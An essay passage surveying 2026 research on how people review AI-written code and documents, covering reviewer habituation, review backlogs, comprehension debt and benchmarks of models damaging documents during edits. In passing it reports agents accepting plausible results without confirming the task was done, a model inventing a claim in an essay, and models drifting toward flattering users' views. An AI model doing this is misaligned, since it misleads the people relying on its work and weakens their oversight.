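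Records from GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code and review changes to it, look less reassuring. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests (proposed code changes) in the same projects. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and other AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Humans who took part were often telling the agent what to do next instead of evaluating the code on its own. A project with many human comments can therefore look well supervised even if few people have judged the changes.

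*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line commenting fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects declined, and the typical agent pull request didn't get smaller. The study interprets this as reflexive approval under a growing workload.

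That is plausible, but the reviewers might also have learned, correctly, that certain agents' code was usually fine. Size is a poor measure of whether code is correct, and the figures don't include the number of missed faults. Researchers would have to check the code the reviewers approved to tell justified trust from carelessness.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same share as for human-written ones. The paper presents this as conflicting with the evidence of habituation. Both findings could be true, because if more developers click "approve" after a quick look, fewer changes go unreviewed but the average review gets shallower.

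Agarwal and colleagues also found that 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work depends on whether that developer counts as an outside reviewer or as the author. If the developer counts as the author, much of the agents' work has had no independent review. The editor is in the same position when she checks articles that she asked an agent to rewrite.

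Neither the surveys nor the GitHub records measure how many errors reviewers miss. Practitioners are clearly wary of AI-written code when asked about it, but it is unclear from the records how much of that wariness they keep in their everyday work.

### Why errors get past reviewers

Researchers give several explanations for missed errors, and some have much better evidence than others.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. An error of commission is accepting a wrong suggestion, as the editor would if she approved a reversed warning. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem that the system didn't deal with. For example, the editor might never look for missing paragraphs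 because the agent reported no errors.

Spinellis's essay argues from research into automation in other fields and reports no experiment of its own. The evidence from code review is mixed. Anthropic's testers accepted wrong suggestions, but the experiment didn't test whether they would have accepted the same commands from a human colleague. The experiments that varied whether the supposed author was a person or a machine found no sign that people favor the machine. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, which fits automation bias but might equally reflect a general preference for speed.

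In an early, often-cited experiment with 47 participants, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the assistant was much weaker than current agents and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing it.

**Habituation** means that people respond less to something the more often they meet it. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings as they are repeated, but leave it to future studies to test the hypothesis that the same happens with coding agents' approval requests. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is the best evidence so far for that hypothesis, although boredom or tiredness could produce the same pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* suggests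 that a similar effect may occur over a longer period when people review whole pull requests. If habituation is the cause, asking the editor to confirm each of 1,200 files would probably make her a worse judge of the last few hundred.

The rarity of errors may make this worse. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that when an automated system rarely goes wrong, its users get little practice at noticing when it does. If the editor read all 1,200 articles, she would come across a reversed warning once in every 200 on average. A better model might reverse only one warning in the whole collection, which would be safer for customers but would give her even less practice.

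None of the 2026 studies varied how common faults were to test whether people miss more of them when they are rare. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session, so its testers faced a rare fault, but no group faced frequent ones. In the Auckland course, faults were common and the students expected them. The students did well, but they also had tests to help them, so comparing the two studies reveals little about the effect of rarity.

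Mistakes in AI output can be hard to spot. Spinellis argues that they tend to look plausible because language models produce likely sequences of words or code. A person's mistake often comes with signs of confusion, and a reviewer who thinks about the problem differently has a good chance of finding it. The sentence "You should switch the router off while the light is flashing" would show no such signs even if it were wrong.

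Agarwal and colleagues built a theory from 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions, initially sorted by a language model. One of its main claims is that clean, conventional-looking code lowers a reviewer's guard, so the reviewer reads less deeply and misses more. They say skepticism can make up for this, especially in people who have seen a model give different answers to the same request. They offer the theory as something to test, and its sources are practitioners' opinions, including those of companies with products to sell. Wu's finding that 51% of developers had trouble with plausible-looking code supports the theory, but the figure is self-reported.

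In the closest experiment, Singh's developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Complex code doesn't always look polished, and some of Khojah's participants said that strangely complicated code made them suspicious if they thought an AI had written it. Polish and complexity may both make reviewers miss errors, but the evidence for complexity is stronger.

**Missing intent** makes it harder to tell what counts as an error. When a colleague writes an odd line of code, the reviewer can ask why or assume there was a reason. Agarwal and colleagues argue that with agent-written code there may have been no human reason, so the reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do before judging whether it does it. This takes time, and a reviewer who guesses wrong may think faulty code is correct. Their evidence is again what practitioners say, but it is consistent with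 Wu's survey, in which 59% of developers rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, more than for any other activity.

Khojah's experiment, which observed people reviewing code, offers some support for this. The labels included the request that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven as an explanation of what the code was for, and two as both. The recording of one participant who treated it as a requirement shows their eyes moving back and forth between the request and the code.

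The editor's request would be of limited help to a reviewer, because it was worded so loosely that a programmer could reasonably conclude that the stripping line matched it. The editor could say that she wanted to keep the repair line's number, but only if somebody asked her what should happen to text below the notice.

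## What happens when output outpaces understanding?

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can catch errors only in what she has time to read. The pipeline may have finished the editor's 1,200 help articles in an afternoon. Each article has about 800 words, so the old and new versions together come to about 1.92 million words. At 200 words a minute, she would need 160 hours, or four full working weeks, to read them all. At three minutes an article, she would need 60 hours and could only skim.

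If she doesn't read the 1,200 articles, she risks publishing errors now. She will also be in charge of articles that nobody at the firm has read, which may matter more the next time something has to change.

### Why a backlog keeps growing

A one-off job ends, but suppose the firm keeps the pipeline running and it produces 100 rewritten articles a week. The editor can spare ten hours a week for checking, which is enough for 75 articles at eight minutes each, so the backlog grows by 25 a week. After a year, 1,300 articles are waiting, and a new one will wait more than 17 weeks to be checked. If the pipeline produced only 80 articles a week, the backlog would still grow indefinitely, though by only five articles a week.

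The editor can keep up by spending six minutes on each article instead of eight, but she would read less closely. She can keep reading carefully and accept the delay, or she can publish 25 articles a week unread. She could also run the pipeline less often or find more reviewers, but then the firm loses some of the savings it wanted.

### More code, somewhat more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra output in software reaches a release. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who took up AI tools, and compared each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%, the number of projects that developers contributed to by 50%,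 and the number of releases (packaged versions of a program) by only 30%.

The effect also shrinks within a single type of tool:

| Demirer and colleagues: increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects contributed to | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

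Line counts probably exaggerate the gain, because agents tend to write wordier code. The release figures may understate it, since a release counts once whether it contains one new feature or ten. But these errors would have to be large to explain the whole gap between 741% and 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing and coordinating. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. If it is high, a lot of extra code can make up for a shortage of review. They estimate it at 0.25, which suggests that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of review.

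With their fitted values, multiplying the amount of code by *A* while human work stays the same multiplies the next stage's output by (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 43%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only about 59%, and each later stage passes on only part of that gain.

Demirer and colleagues call this exercise suggestive. They fitted the model to the autocomplete data alone and assumed that every stage has the same elasticity. When they applied it to interactive agents, it underestimated the increase in files, commits and pull requests, probably because those agents also help with the later stages. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools improve. The human work in the model also includes design decisions, so 0.25 doesn't measure review alone.

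### What gave way at software companies

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company reached the target in ten months.

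By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

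People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later about 310. Humans reviewed roughly 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310, so the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The company filled much of the gap with automated review, whose share of pull requests rose from about 19% to 84%. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, also suggests that a growing volume of pull requests pushes developers toward AI review. It found no support for the idea that AI review then solves the volume problem.

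A much larger study points to delay instead. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes the November 2026 version of a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They had data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7%. Resolved issues, a rough count of finished tasks, rose by 13.7%, though this result is borderline. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%.

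Reviewers at these firms seem to have become more thorough, since they wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that the firms also shifted labor toward review, with time spent on coding falling by 22.7% and time spent on review rising by 43.4%. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew his claim from earlier that week that most teams respond to the increased output by approving it with little scrutiny.

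The two studies' findings may differ because reviewers were under different amounts of pressure. A firm can probably absorb a third more pull requests by moving some people from writing to reviewing, but that is much harder when the number triples. The company that He and colleagues studied had also made merged pull requests its public target, which a long review queue would have hurt but hasty approvals would not.

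In an industry survey by LeadDev, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in that answer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 38% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders said review had become slower since they adopted AI, and 25% said it had become faster. Most (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, so some of those reviews may be shallow.

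The heaviest users of agents may get the least review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined GitHub projects belonging to AI developers and other organizations with notable AI projects. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. Among people running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

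### Did quality fall?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study period than at the start. That share should have risen if hurried reviewers were letting many more bad changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

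This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Some of the reviews people skipped may have been of little use.

But somebody has to notice a fault before they can undo it. If the editor publishes all 1,200 articles, her revert rate will be zero until a customer complains. Even when developers notice a fault, they often correct it with a new change instead of reverting the old one. At He's company, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, while pull requests in general grew 1.8-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced.

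He and colleagues also warn that revert rates miss defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, which may take years to matter. Woodruff notes that bug reports are far from a count of outages, and that firms that pay for engineering analytics, like those in Chen and Stratton's data, are probably more disciplined than most. Many companies couldn't answer the question from their own records either, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organization tracks defects that reach users.

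### Who bears the cost of review

When people wrote code by hand, a senior engineer could usually review it faster than a junior engineer could write it. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) argues that AI has reversed this, because a junior engineer can now generate code faster than a senior engineer can check it. Generating code therefore often saves time for one person but leaves someone else to spend time reviewing it.

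*Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls the work passed on in this way "reviewability debt". A correct pull request can still take a long time to review if nobody has explained why it is needed, shown that it works or agreed to maintain it. The author saves an hour by omitting these things, and the reviewer has to work them out from the code.

The problem is particularly bad in open-source projects, where strangers can submit changes and volunteers often review them. Some projects have tried to shift the burden back to contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects it examined. Most of these policies allowed AI help, but 74% required a human to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

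Honest newcomers may also find it harder to get their work accepted. The same paper cites an analysis by Afroz and colleagues of 294 projects, in which the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Reviewers with too little time may find it easiest to turn away people they don't know.

Within firms, people who already know the code tend to do most of the reviewing. In Chen and Stratton's data, they did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, so a firm can't quickly clear a backlog by hiring.

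The editor is both author and reviewer, so she has to do the 160 hours of checking herself. If she doesn't, her customers will, and they don't have the old articles to compare against.

### Comprehension debt

A developer who reviews a colleague's change also learns how that part of the program now works, and is better prepared to judge the next change. Skipping a review may therefore do harm even if the change was fine, because one fewer person will be able to review that part of the program later.

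Osmani defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code exists in a system and how much of it any human understands. Storey, who calls it cognitive debt, contrasts it with technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that make it harder to change later. A programmer can find technical debt by reading the code, but cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team can have a lot of it even if an agent has written very clear code. Storey lists some warning signs: people hesitate to make changes because they fear side effects, rely on one or two colleagues who know how things work, or feel that the system is becoming a black box.

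Comprehension debt can build up in text as well as code. If the editor publishes the new versions of her 1,200 articles unread, she will know the old articles well but not the ones on the website. If she runs another rewrite next year and compares its output with this year's versions, the repair line's number will be missing from both, so the comparison won't reveal the omission.

The size of the problem is hard to judge because there is no accepted way to measure it. Storey lists measurement as an open research question, and her main example is a single student team. In the LeadDev survey, only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and they may misjudge how well they understand either kind.

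### Does delegating the work weaken the ability to check it?

Better evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which Osmani summarizes. In it, 52 software engineers completed a task with an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The two groups took about the same time, but on a quiz afterwards the group with AI scored 50% and the group without it scored 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though Osmani calls it "17% lower". It was largest in debugging, which is close to what a reviewer has to do.

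How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who had it write their code scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%, about as well as the group that had no assistant. This comparison is weaker than the main result because participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask good questions might have learned more anyway. The trial also tested people who were learning something new, so it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have.

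Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can erode the understanding people need in an emergency. As Haldar explains her argument, she was writing about industrial plants where machines did most of the work and a person watched them, ready to step in if an alarm went off. Automation takes away the easy, regular parts of the job and leaves the person with the rare and difficult ones. But people built and maintained their understanding of the work by doing the regular parts.

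Something similar could happen to a developer who used to fix ten small bugs a week and now leaves them to an agent. She sees only the bugs the agent couldn't fix, and she has to tackle them without what she would have learned from fixing the others. Haldar thinks this stage is the worst, because agents are good enough that people lose touch with the code but not good enough to be trusted.

The analogy has limits. Somebody watching a chemical plant may have only minutes to act, whereas the editor can usually restore the old articles and take a week to find out what went wrong. She can also stay in practice by writing and editing some articles herself.

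### Can people rebuild understanding when they need it?

Haldar takes Bainbridge's warning seriously but thinks the word "debt" biases the discussion. Mortgages let people buy houses decades before they could pay cash, and people in finance call borrowing "leverage". A startup still looking for a product people want may be right to write messy code, because it gains speed now in exchange for more maintenance later. Haldar thinks that working without every detail in mind can be a similar trade-off. He also says that leverage magnifies losses as well as gains, so people need to understand the risk they are taking.

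This is a good argument for work that people will soon throw away. A team that tries ten prototypes and keeps one would waste most of its effort if it studied all ten. The argument is less convincing for work that lasts. Someone with a mortgage knows how much they owe and when the payments are due, but a team that puts off understanding its work doesn't know how much it will have to learn later, or when. The editor, who would have called her job low-risk, doesn't know either.

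Putting off understanding is also much safer if the editor can quickly work out how something works when she needs to know. Agents make this easier. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If a customer complains about a missing phone number, the editor can ask an agent what the stripping line does, get an answer within a minute and use it to find the other damaged articles. This takes far less time than spending 160 hours in advance in case something is wrong.

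But this depends on what she has kept. Without the old articles, she could learn that the program had deleted text, but not what the text said. Reasons are even harder to recover than text. An agent can always produce a plausible explanation of why a program works in a certain way, even if no human ever had a reason for it. Naur's second group of programmers had full documentation and still misjudged the compiler they were extending.

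The operator also needs the time and skill to use the answer. If a payroll pipeline fails the day before payday, its operator may have only a few hours to understand a program that nobody has read. If Bainbridge is right, the operator will also be out of practice. None of these studies measured how long people take to rebuild their understanding of generated work, or how often they get it wrong.

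The biggest weakness of waiting is that people need a signal to start. A crash gives one immediately, but a silent error may give none for months. The editor can reasonably put off learning how the stripping step works if she keeps the originals and a missing phone number does little harm, but she can't delay checking the warnings, because the first sign of an error may be a customer who switched off the router while the light was flashing.

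## What is different when the pipeline rewrites prose and documents?

A program with a missing line will often crash, and if it doesn't, a test may still catch the fault. But a help article with a missing paragraph displays normally, and nobody can run it to see whether it works or rerun a set of tests after each change, as programmers do with code.

A program can still check parts of the text. For the router articles, it could check that every phone number in the old version appears in the new one, which would expose many of the 40 lost paragraphs. But it couldn't easily check whether a sentence still means the same thing. Suppose the model changes "The light may flash during an update" to "The light flashes during an update". The new sentence is shorter and plainer, but it implies that something has gone wrong if the light stays off, which the firm never claimed.

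A full rewrite also makes the diff nearly useless, as the editor found. Programmers have the same trouble when an agent reorganizes a whole file, but they can measure the unnecessary changes if they know the smallest correct fix. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) asked models to repair programs for which that fix was known, and measured unnecessary changes separately from whether the program worked. GPT-5.5 in its High setting repaired 82.3% of the programs at the first attempt, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7. A request for "plainer language" has no smallest correct fix, so nobody can say which of the model's changes to an article were unnecessary.

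Prose has the advantage that the editor can read it. A clumsy sentence also rarely hurts anyone, whereas one wrong character can stop a program.

### Editing a document and then undoing the edit

To measure how much models damage documents, someone would normally have to write the correct version of each edited document for comparison. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research avoided this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one list, ordered by date. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference in content is damage.

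They call this pair of edits a round trip. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has each model complete ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits (interactions), on the same material. It has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation, subtitles and recipes. The main documents are real documents from the web, 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). Each set has five to ten pairs of edits, which repeat if there are fewer than ten. The model also receives some related documents that it doesn't need, as it might in an office.

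For every field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into parts and compares them with the parts of the original. A recipe's score depends 40% on its ingredients, 40% on its steps and 20% on its tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. A score of 100 means that all the content has been preserved.

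All 19 models lost content. The three best lost about 25% on average after 20 interactions, and the average loss across all models was 50%. The table shows six of the models. Its last column is calculated, and shows where each model would have ended if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
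|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 0 |

The results varied greatly between fields. Laban and colleagues called a model ready for a field if it still scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python was the only field where most models met that standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly structured material than on ordinary language. An operator who has seen an agent handle code without loss therefore has little reason to expect the same with documents.

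### Why the loss slows down

At a constant rate of loss, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have kept 96.8% of its score in each of ten round trips and ended at about 72%. It ended almost nine points higher. It lost 11 points in the first four round trips and only 3 in the last four.

One likely reason is that the damage is concentrated in some of the documents. If three quarters of the documents survived every round trip intact and the other quarter lost 12.8% of their remaining content each time, the average would be 96.8 after one round trip, as measured, and about 81 after ten. The fragile documents would lose most of their content early and have less left to lose later.

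This simple example is invented, but the records of individual runs are consistent with it. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a document lost at least 10 points in a single round trip. These failures accounted for about 80% of the damage. 62% of Gemini's runs finished without one. Stronger models had critical failures later and less often, but they were no better than weaker models at avoiding small errors.

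The repeated edits may also have slowed the loss. If a model drops the dates the first time it reorders a list, it can't drop them again when it repeats the edit. But when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions with several GPT models, all of them kept losing content, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60.

So an operator can't tell much about any particular document from the average loss. A rewrite might preserve most of the editor's articles almost perfectly but lose something important in a few, and those few would look like the rest. A short trial is also a poor predictor of how a long job will go. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two interactions and almost 16 points apart after 20.

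### Damage that is hard to detect

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. This makes the better models' errors harder to find with simple checks. A program that counts ingredients can catch a recipe that has lost two of its twelve, but not one that keeps all twelve and changes the butter from 200 grams to 800. The editor's two faults differ in the same way, since a word count might reveal some of the missing paragraphs but wouldn't reveal a missing "not".

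Laban and colleagues also tested whether general-purpose similarity measures could replace their 52 specialized programs. Some of these measures compare characters or words, while others convert each document into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and compare the lists. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how closely two documents agreed in meaning.

GPT 5.4 did best, but not well. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the specialized scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.47 without the easy cases, in which the damaged document was much longer or shorter than the original. At that level, the ratings explain less than a quarter of the variation in damage. The AI judge and the measures of meaning tended to score damaged documents too high, because the documents still looked similar overall. Word-by-word comparison tended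 to score documents too low, because it penalized harmless rewording. The editor would have both problems, because her articles are supposed to look different and still mean the same.

### Do tools help?

In this test, GPT models did more damage to documents when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. Four models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, and GPT 5.4 scored about 3 points lower. The models needed 8 to 12 tool calls per task, which gave them more text to keep track of. Running code should reduce damage, because a model can change one part of a document without retyping the rest, but the models often retyped the files anyway.

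Tools may still be useful for editing, because the benchmark deliberately left out jobs that a short program can do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Replacing "Fernlink" with "Fernhub" is one of those jobs, and a code step will do it without changing any other word. The editor will probably get better results by giving the model only the work that a program can't do, and as little text as possible at a time. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8.

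### What a round trip can't measure

The score covers both an edit and its reversal, so if a price is wrong at the end, nobody can tell from the score which of the two introduced the error. A model could also score well after doing the first edit badly, if the bad edit is easy to reverse. In a check of more than 12,000 steps, an AI judge classified about one in six as only partly carrying out the instruction. Partial edits are usually easier to undo, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models edit.

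More importantly for the help articles, the method works only for edits that have a single correct reversal. "Rewrite this in plainer language" has none, because many originals could lead to the same plain sentence. DELEGATE-52 therefore tests exact reorganization and conversion, and leaves out the kind of rewriting the editor asked for. She can't infer from the 25% figure that she will lose a quarter of her content, also because she runs the model once on each article, not 20 times.

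Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) responds to the attention the paper had received. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says the score doesn't measure whether a user would be satisfied or the task succeeded. It also says the researchers' tools were simpler than those in commercial products, which can add checking loops and software for a particular type of document. These qualifications are fair, but Microsoft sells such products, and the note gives no figures for how much the additions help.

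The scores are also getting old. GPT 5.4 dates from March 2026, and the results don't cover later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The version of GPT 4o that ended at 14.7 came out only 16 months before GPT 5.4, which ended at 71.5. If progress has continued at anything like that rate, the best current models lose less than 25%, but we can't assume they lose nothing.

### Changing too little

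Models can also damage a document by leaving a sentence alone. Suppose the firm's support line used to be open day and night and now closes at six. The editor asks a model to correct the opening hours in an article, and it does, but three paragraphs later it leaves in "Call us whenever you need help", which is no longer true.

*EditPropBench* (2026) tests this with scientific manuscripts. The researchers change one fact, record which other sentences depend on it, and check whether an AI editor updates them. The difficult cases are claims that depend on the fact without repeating it, like the invitation to call at any time. On these, five AI systems scored between 0.148 and 0.705, so even the best missed roughly 30% of the claims it should have changed. The systems still did better overall than search-and-replace, which can't find a sentence that doesn't contain the old wording.

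A reviewer who relies on the diff will miss this kind of error, because the diff doesn't show the faulty sentence. To catch it, she has to know the document well enough to ask what else the new fact affects.

Office documents also have content that is invisible on the page. A spreadsheet cell may show 60 because somebody typed 60 or because a formula adds up three orders. If an agent replaces the formula with the number, the sheet looks right until someone changes an order. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of agents working on complex documents, found this sort of damage to formulas, heading levels, bookmarks and validation rules (which limit what a user may enter). Agents also lost track of the whole document over several edits, leaving outdated or misplaced parts behind. Most often, they failed by accepting results that looked plausible without confirming that they did what the task required.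 A human reviewer who looks only at the printed page would make the same mistake.

### Emphasis and voice

An edit can keep every fact and still change what readers take away. If the model moves "Do not switch the router off" from the first line of a help article to the last, fewer customers will see the warning in time. Alpert (2026) argues in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* that every rewording changes the meaning, and that information is bound to be lost when the rewriter doesn't have the author's detailed idea of what the text should convey.

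Her title, taken literally, is too strong for many purposes. Changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms loses nothing important, and the editor wants her articles to read differently. The useful part of the argument is that someone has to decide which differences matter. That depends on what the text is for, and the model may not have that information.

The evidence on voice is clearer for suggestions than for complete rewrites. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing toward Western styles, even though participants could refuse each suggestion as it appeared. Someone who receives a finished rewrite must first notice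 that the style has changed, and may have no reason to look for this in text that reads smoothly.

A firm may want a uniform voice in its help articles, but uniformity does more harm in a personal letter or an essay, where readers use the wording to judge how the writer feels and how sure she is.

### Does approving a sentence make it yours?

This leads to a dispute about whether authors who read and approve AI-written prose, then publish it under their own names, mean everything it says.

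Alpert thinks they can, if they do enough work. Her essay reproduces a policy she wrote for engineers at Clay, which lets them draft with AI but requires them to stand behind every idea and sentence. If a colleague asks what a line means, the engineer may not answer that the AI wrote it. She also warns that engineers who draft with AI will probably understand the subject less well, because deciding what to emphasize and how to arrange it is part of thinking it through. A technical plan is supposed to show that somebody has thought about the problem, but a generated plan can look the same when nobody has.

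A harder version of this objection is that approving a sentence tests the editor's understanding less than writing it does. To write about how the router behaves during an update, she has to decide whether the light always flashes, but she may approve a sentence about it without noticing that question, because she only has to find nothing wrong.

Stafiniak (2026), in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*, defends a looser arrangement. He wrote the essay with Claude, which his blog credits. He says his articles aren't a faithful record of his considered views. Some of the arguments, examples and citations come from the model, and he keeps them because they are interesting, even if he wouldn't have written them himself. He compares his role to a curator's. He argues that thinking and writing sentences are separate activities, and that for someone with a full-time job, the alternative to an AI-written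 article is often no article.

He also warns that a current model can build a whole coherent case, with arguments and citations, that has drifted toward what the user would like to be true. He thinks this has replaced polished prose around an empty idea as the main danger. A user who begins with a clear thesis can get back a more flattering version of it and not notice.

Stafiniak's essay contains a fluent but invented claim, near the end, that a friend challenged the authors after reading a draft. Stafiniak added a correction in brackets explaining that the friend had never seen the article. He could catch the error because it was about his own life. A reader would have had no reason to doubt the claim, and Stafiniak might have missed a similar invention about a philosopher he had read years ago.

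The two sides are partly talking about different things, responsibility for a text and belief in what it says. People can take responsibility for words they didn't write, as politicians do with speeches and companies do with contracts, and readers can hold them to it. But signing a text doesn't show that someone considered each claim in it. The editor's approval makes her answerable for the sentence about the flashing light, even if she never thought about it. Her approval is good evidence of what she believes only if she could explain the sentence and would have rejected it had it been wrong.

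By that standard, an author can mean every claim in a two-page letter that an AI drafted if she checks each one, but nobody can check 1,200 articles that way in an afternoon. Stafiniak's open labeling helps readers know what they are getting, and he also suggests separating the claims an author would defend from those he is only trying out. That separation works for speculative philosophy, where a reader can treat an argument as a conjecture, but not for a safety warning or for a court filing in which the cited case has to exist.

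### Writing instructions for documents nobody has read

Some pipelines use models to extract or sort the contents of thousands of documents. The editor might use one to find every safety warning, so that she can keep the warnings out of the rewriting step. She has to tell the model what counts as a warning. "Do not switch the router off" obviously does, but she may not think of "The case can get hot" until she sees that the model has missed it.

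Shankar and colleagues describe this circular problem in *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025). People need to understand their documents to write a good pipeline, but they often need a pipeline to find out what the documents contain. They also have to learn how the model behaves, since it can interpret the same instruction differently in different documents. A bad result may mean that the editor didn't know what her articles contained, that she described it poorly, or that the model failed to follow a good description. Each problem needs a different fix, and she may not be able to tell from the output alone which one she needs.

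The researchers built DocWrangler, a program for developing such pipelines. They watched ten people use it while thinking aloud, and collected more than 1,500 interactions from a public version. Some users began with a deliberately vague instruction to learn what was in their data or what the model could do. Others turned open-ended questions into classifications because those were easier to check. The editor could likewise ask for a label of "contains a warning" or "contains no warning" instead of a summary of each article's safety advice. She could check the label fairly quickly, while the summary would take careful reading to verify.

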